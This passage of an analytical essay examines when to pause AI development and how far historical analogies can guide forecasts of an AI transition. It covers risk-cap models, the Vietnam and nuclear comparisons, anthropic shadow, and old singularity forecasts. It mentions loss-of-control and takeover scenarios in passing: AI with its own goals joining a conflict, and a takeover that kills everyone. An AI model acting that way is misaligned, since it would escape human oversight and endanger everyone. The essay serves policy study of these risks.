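Bostrom's ideas about when to pause are useful even to people who reject his standard. Before AGI exists, safety researchers must study weaker systems and guess what AGI will be like. Once it exists, they can examine it directly and get its help, so he expects a few weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then perhaps a year of fairly rapid progress, and slower gains after that. He therefore often recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for months or a few years before fully deploying it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But the pause would come when competition was fiercest, and a company that had raced to build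 AGI first would have to stop while its rivals caught up.

### Slowing only the most dangerous stretch

If a few steps carry most of the danger, people could hurry through the rest. Suppose nineteen of the twenty steps each have a 0.5% chance of failure and the last has a 10% chance. Over a century, the total risk is again about 33%. If people rush through all twenty in ten years and this doubles every failure rate, the total is about 35%. But if they rush only the first nineteen and spend an extra five years on the last, which keeps its risk at 10%, the total falls to about 28%. Slowing down only for the dangerous step is safer than either uniform speed, provided people can recognise that step before they take it.

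The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that time is most valuable late in an intelligence explosion, when the danger is greatest and AI can do the most to help with safety. Its preferred method, if regulators could do it well, is to cap each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, for example at 1% a month, and have outside assessors judge whether the company is within the limit. This would let companies move fast when it was safe.

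A monthly cap doesn't limit the total, though. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for a year and a half, the chance of catastrophe would be

1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42%

The economist Li Gan models the proposal in more detail in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). He takes his main numbers from the AI Futures Project, including an 18-month path from AI that fully automates programming to AI that surpasses top experts, with a 75% chance of losing control along the way. In his scenario, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. A year's pause at the beginning adds little risk, because the early systems aren't very dangerous, and it reduces the total risk to 40% if researchers spend the year learning how to make later systems safer.

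Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match the AI Futures Project's own guess about the effect of regulation, so the 40% isn't independent evidence that a pause would work. Other estimates of the danger are much lower than 75%. Surveys of AI researchers, for example, have found medians of 5–10%.

His model does show why the timing of a pause matters. By the end of the 18 months, running the newest system is so dangerous that pausing for a month without switching it off would carry a risk of more than 40%. Developers would need to stop before they built such a system, or go back to an older one while they worked on safety. Bostrom and the AI Futures Project both emphasise that a late pause gives researchers better tools, but it can also mean keeping a more dangerous system running during the pause.

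A trigger agreed in advance, like the one MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, could help developers avoid stopping too late. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes slowing down only if automated AI research crosses such a threshold. The AI Futures Project would go much further and delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). At the invented state risk of 0.2% a year, waiting 13 more years would add about 2.6 percentage points to the total risk. The delay would be worth it if it reduced the risk from superintelligence by more than that, and if the world was no more dangerous than usual during the wait.

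### How much worse is a hurried step?

People who want to speed up and people who want to slow down could agree on most of the invented calculation and still disagree about how much haste raises the failure rate of each step, which determines the result. Nobody has measured this for AI. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes either. The two questions are closely related, because one way haste adds danger is by leaving less time for that research.

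AI companies could start by comparing how many serious faults they find after release in models they tested for a long time and in models they tested briefly. They would have to allow for differences between the models, since a company may spend longer testing a model it already distrusts. Calendar time could also be a poor measure of testing, because if AI does most of it, one week might cover more than people used to cover in six months. The multiplier could then stay close to 1 even in a very fast transition, as long as safety work sped up as much as everything else.

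AI development can also speed up without becoming more careless. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competing AI companies and finds that giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can make it either safer or more dangerous, depending on how the companies divide their effort between speed and safety. So a government that couldn't slow the race might still make each step safer by changing what companies gain from neglecting safety.

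## How far can the analogies be trusted?

Nobody has measured how much haste would add to the danger from AI, so people predicting the transition mostly rely on history. The world wars, the atomic bomb, the Asian booms and the electric motor each have their own weaknesses as guides, and they also share some.

### Picking the example

Writers can find real similarities to 1914 or 1945 if they expect upheaval, or to electricity if they expect calm. Suppose history contained twenty bursts of rapid technological change, and a great war followed four of them. Someone who studied only the four wars would find rapid change before every one, even though only 20% of the bursts were followed by one. Judging whether rapid change makes great wars more likely also requires knowing how often they follow ordinary periods. Aschenbrenner starts from the upheavals. Narayanan and Kapoor use the better method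 of starting from technologies, but they leave out military ones.

Political leaders choose examples too, sometimes disastrously. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong argues that leaders use analogies to think through decisions, not only to sell them afterward. He finds that three analogies can account for American choices in Vietnam: the Korean War, France's defeat at Dien Bien Phu, and the Munich agreement of 1938, which gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia. *Beware of Munich* (Khong 2021) quotes a note that President Lyndon Johnson wrote to himself: "To give in = another Munich." Anyone who accepted that comparison had already decided what was at stake and whether force would work. But the judgment about force was a guess, since nobody knows whether a firmer Britain would have stopped Hitler.

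The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May collected similar cases in *Thinking in Time* (1986). As The New York Review of Books recounts, President Truman had the 1930s in mind when he sent troops to defend South Korea in 1950. Neustadt and May support that decision. But the lesson Truman drew from the 1930s was to stop aggressors, which gave him no reason to invade North Korea. He did so anyway, and China entered the war. In 1976 President Gerald Ford's advisers remembered the influenza of 1918, and the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came.

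People can also choose the right historical case but compare the present with the wrong point in it. In 1965 McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, wrote a memo arguing that the American position in Vietnam was nothing like the French one in 1954. Neustadt and May think a fairer comparison was with the French position three or four years earlier, when France had fewer troops in the war and lighter losses. The nuclear comparison has the same problem, because the lessons for AI differ depending on whether the comparison is with 1938, 1946 or 1962. Hatz finds that early studies mostly examined the first years of the bomb, while recent ones look more at later treaties and inspections. She suggests that the most relevant period may change faster than researchers can study it.

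Neustadt and May wanted officials to list what they knew, what was unclear and what they were presuming, and then how the present situation was like and unlike the past one. Donato (2024), in *A Framework for Foresight*, reports that May wanted at least three likenesses and three differences. Donato's example of success is the Cuban missile crisis, when a comparison with Pearl Harbor helped persuade Kennedy not to launch a surprise air strike.

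Another of their tests is to ask what new evidence would change someone's mind, a question the doctor Russell Alexander put to his colleagues during the swine flu debate. The 1945 comparison for AI should become less convincing if rivals stay within a few months of the leader, and the electricity comparison should become less convincing if AI research keeps speeding up.

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, shows that the choice of analogy depends on facts about AI itself. If AI is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor, nuclear governance may be a good model. If it is dangerous but easy to obtain, genetic engineering may be a better one, and if it poses little risk, the internet may be. People have to know which of these is true before they choose an analogy, so they can't learn it from the analogy.

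### What survivors can see

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that the historical record understates the risk of catastrophes that kill all observers, because no one would be left to look back on one. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the effect with a single possible catastrophe.

Imagine 1,000 worlds, each with a 20% chance of a terrible war, and suppose only one war in ten leaves any historians. War breaks out in 200 worlds, and 20 of those still have historians. So do the 800 peaceful worlds. Of the 820 worlds with historians, only 20, or 2.4%, have a war in their records. A historian who took that figure as the risk would be too low by a factor of

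(1 − P + P × Q) / Q = 8.2

where P is the true chance of war (0.2) and Q is the chance that historians survive one (0.1). If historians survived nine wars in ten, the factor would be only about 1.1.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that this bias exists. An example from the philosopher John Leslie suggests why someone might agree. A prisoner who survives a firing squad could not have observed being shot dead, but should still suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. Similarly, people who have survived for a long time have some reason to think the risk was low, even though they couldn't have observed the alternative.

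The dispute matters little for most of the comparisons with the twentieth century, because both world wars left many people alive to study them, and most nuclear wars probably would have too. It matters more for an AI takeover that would kill everyone, because anyone who checked the record would find that no such takeover had happened.

### A technology that can plan

No earlier technology, including the printing press and the electric motor, could plan, persuade people or do research. This is the most serious objection to all the comparisons, but it doesn't settle whether the period would be more or less volatile than they suggest. AI that can do research could remove delays that slowed earlier inventions. AI with goals of its own could become a third party in a conflict between two governments, which didn't happen in any twentieth-century crisis. But AI could also give better advice than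 any general gave in July 1914.

Because an intelligence explosion would be new, history is probably a better guide to the causes of conflict than to timing, at least while people still make the important decisions. The Baruch Plan failed largely because neither side would give up its advantage first, and governments could behave the same way over AI. The forty years it took to electrify American factories are a much weaker guide, because that pace depended on how fast people could learn and build without AI's help.

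### Useful without being similar

Hatz reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. Her main finding is that researchers can learn from the comparison even where the two technologies differ greatly. They borrow concepts such as deterrence to describe both the similarities and the differences. They also find warnings, such as Toby Ord's argument that secrecy won't provide much time for last-minute safety work, because Soviet spies infiltrated even the Manhattan Project. Finally, they find precedents for radical proposals. Serious officials once considered handing every uranium mine to an international authority, which makes it harder to dismiss similar ideas for AI chips as absurd.

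Hatz included only works that drew on a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations for AI, so her sample leans towards people who already found the analogy useful. She also notes that nuclear history happened only once, so nobody can test what would have happened otherwise. More importantly, none of these uses gives a probability. A concept or a warning can improve a policy without showing how likely a war is. Comparisons between AI and the atomic bomb are therefore more reliable as suggestions of what to prepare for than as predictions of what will happen.

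### A disagreement about history

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disagreements about AI are often disagreements about history. "Transformationalists", who think AI will soon change society profoundly, differ from "skeptics" on whether a machine can be truly intelligent, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technology will keep accelerating. On the last question, Fisher and Severini compare how fast innovations and bottlenecks multiply. If bottlenecks multiply faster, progress stagnates. If the two keep pace, progress stays steady. If innovations multiply faster, each one makes the next easier and progress explodes.

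The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis have argued for years, using similar data, about whether technological growth will level off. Modis thinks it follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Kurzweil accepts that single technologies do this, but thinks new ones replace them fast enough to keep overall growth exponential. An exponential curve and the first half of an S-curve look almost the same, so it is hard to tell from the data who is right.

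Fisher and Severini go too far when they say that such questions can't have scientific answers. Since they wrote in January 2025, METR has begun to measure whether AI is speeding up AI research. Its estimate is uncertain, but more data could narrow it. They are more convincing about the longer run, where people still have to decide which past trends to extend.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

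In 1904 the historian Henry Adams predicted something like the singularity. He observed that world coal output had doubled roughly every ten years since 1840, and he proposed a general "law of acceleration". If coal output had kept doubling at that rate, it would now be about 6,000 times its 1900 level, but it is a little more than ten times that level.

In 1909 Adams calculated a date. He thought history passed through phases, and that each lasted the square root of the number of years in the one before. If the mechanical phase ran from 1600 to 1900, an electrical phase would last about 17 years and a final phase about four, so human thought would reach its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000, the limit would come in about

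2000 + √400 + √20 ≈ 2024.5

which Adams gave as 2025. This looks impressively close to some current forecasts, but the method is worthless because the answer depends on the unit. A phase of 300 years is also 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 months is only five years. Adams did better when he was vaguer. He wrote that the human mind had always kept up with new forces so far, but now "would need to jump". The First World War began ten years later.

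The mathematician John von Neumann often gets credit for the idea of a technological singularity, but the attribution rests only on his colleague Stanislaw Ulam's memory of a conversation. Von Neumann's own 1955 essay, *Can We Survive Technology?*, argued that machines had become faster while human reactions and habits had not, so people used the extra speed to do things on a larger scale. For a long time they could expand into new territory, but now the world was running out of room. This is close to what MacAskill and Moorhouse call asymmetric acceleration. Von Neumann expected the resulting crisis to go far beyond all earlier patterns by 1980.

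| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Adams (1909): thought reaches its limit in 1921 or about 2025 | It did not |
| Von Neumann (1955): a crisis beyond earlier patterns by 1980 | The Cuban missile crisis and a huge arms race, but no nuclear war |
| Von Neumann (1955): energy might be almost free within a few decades | Energy is still far from free |
| Von Neumann (1955): people learn to control the climate within decades | They can seed some clouds, and a 1977 treaty bans hostile uses |
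| I. J. Good (1965): an ultraintelligent machine is more likely than not before 2000 | Nobody built one |
| The novelist Vernor Vinge (1993): superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Still open |
| Modis (2005): internet use levels off at about 72% | About 92% of Americans now use it |

These forecasters mostly chose dates that were too early, but the example of Modis shows that people who expect trends to flatten can be wrong too. The forecasters' warnings that institutions would struggle were more accurate than their dates, partly because institutions struggle in almost every decade. The list is too short to give a success rate, and people tend to remember old forecasts that resemble current ones. The list justifies some suspicion of exact dates, but not of the idea that AI could advance very fast.

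### Was AI instability just neglected?

In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a sceptical talk about the case for working on AI risk, Ben Garfinkel (2018) thought it plausible that AI could lead to war between great powers, but said that hardly anyone had studied this and that AI might not be destabilising at all. He also doubted that the instability would have lasting effects. Even a mid-sized war might not matter much, he said, to someone who cares mainly about the distant future, a perspective he called "somewhat callous". He added that a technology can change the world without giving anyone much control over the result. For example, an Englishman in 1780 could have known that industry would be enormously important and still had no idea how to improve life in 2018.

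In an interview for 80,000 Hours, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel said that many of these arguments existed only as short articles. He also suggested that military technology had probably not been the main reason some periods were more warlike than others, and the history of the world wars supports him.

Instability from AI was once barely studied, but there is now much more research. RAND has published studies of preventive attack and of how to survive the transition, and economists and political scientists have built formal models of an AI race. Most of the new work is theory, scenarios and historical comparison. It has made the possible causes of a war much clearer, but it doesn't show how likely one is. Burdette and Demelash think the probability is low, but they can't check this against past cases.

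Garfinkel's doubt about lasting effects now has a better answer. A dictator with an automated army could leave it instructions to follow after the dictator's death. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise worry about commitments that nobody could undo. If either is possible, a short period of instability could affect the very long run. Garfinkel thought irreversible decisions were unlikely any time soon, and nobody has yet made one with AI, so the answer still rests on what future systems could do.

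### Can a forecast create the rivalry it describes?

Gideon Futerman, who studies existential risk, argued in 2024 that Aschenbrenner's story is dangerous because telling it could help make it come true. Futerman draws on securitisation theory, which holds that an issue becomes a matter of security when someone with authority calls it a threat to survival and an audience accepts extraordinary measures against it. Nobody would expect a country to bomb a power station across the border because its pollution killed ten people a year, but many would expect bombing if a missile killed five. Futerman counts 31 uses of "national security" in Aschenbrenner's essays and six of "humanity". If American leaders come to see AI as a race for national survival, they will find it harder to slow down later, and China will have more reason to race.

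The political scientist Nathan Sears, on whose work Futerman relies, examined ten attempts to treat something, such as nuclear weapons, biological weapons or the ozone hole, as a threat to all humanity. He found that these attempts tended to fail when great powers thought mainly about national security. But great powers may also think that way because cooperation is difficult. The ozone hole was easy to treat as a shared problem because companies soon found affordable substitutes for the chemicals that caused it, and giving up those chemicals didn't leave any country open to attack.

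False beliefs can feed an arms race. In the late 1950s many Americans feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By 1961 the Soviet Union had only a handful of missiles that could reach the United States from its own territory, but the United States went on to build about a thousand of one type alone. Beliefs about history can also do damage. The Atlantic Council calls the comparison between Afghanistan and Vietnam a self-fulfilling prophecy that helped bring about the Afghan war's catastrophic end. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

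The obvious reply is that silence would leave governments unprepared if powerful AI is close, and that a rival may already be working on it. People who favour warning governments and people who favour silence can both cite the letter Albert Einstein signed in 1939, drafted largely by Leo Szilard, which warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Nobody could rule that out at the time, and silence might have been disastrous. But the German programme never came close, and the United States finished its own bomb even after American investigators had learned late in 1944 how little the Germans had achieved.

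Futerman's charge undermines Aschenbrenner's claim that rivalry is inevitable. It doesn't show that Aschenbrenner's forecast is wrong, since a forecast that caused a race would still be right about the race. Governments could prepare without racing, by protecting AI models from theft and learning what rivals are doing, and they could describe loss of control as a danger to every country. That warning would still alarm people, but it would give a rival less reason to think the United States was preparing to dominate it.

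### The comparisons side by side

| Comparison | What it shares with an AI transition | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The century from 1925 compressed into ten years | Inventions that arrive faster than governments can adapt | A reason for politics to speed up too, and machines that help people decide |
| July 1914 | Fear of a rising rival, and a belief that a brief lead could be decisive | Nuclear deterrence, and a shift in power within months |
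| The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–49 | A sudden lead that rivals rush to match | Private developers, and a technology useful in almost every industry |
| The Cuban missile crisis | Leaders with only days to decide, and mistakes by subordinates | Weapons whose abilities nobody understands, and software that acts faster than people |
| Countries that industrialised quickly | Decades of change in a few years, with slow institutions | A leading country with nobody to copy, and machines that could also do the new jobs |
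| Electric factories | A general technology that firms must reorganise around | Delivery through existing computers, and serious harm from a single use |
| Earlier jumps in economic growth | A possible lasting increase in the speed of growth | A jump within a few years, and governments that can see it coming |
| Genetic engineering | Scientists who worried early about a technique that many people could use | An open race between great powers, and tools that pursue goals |
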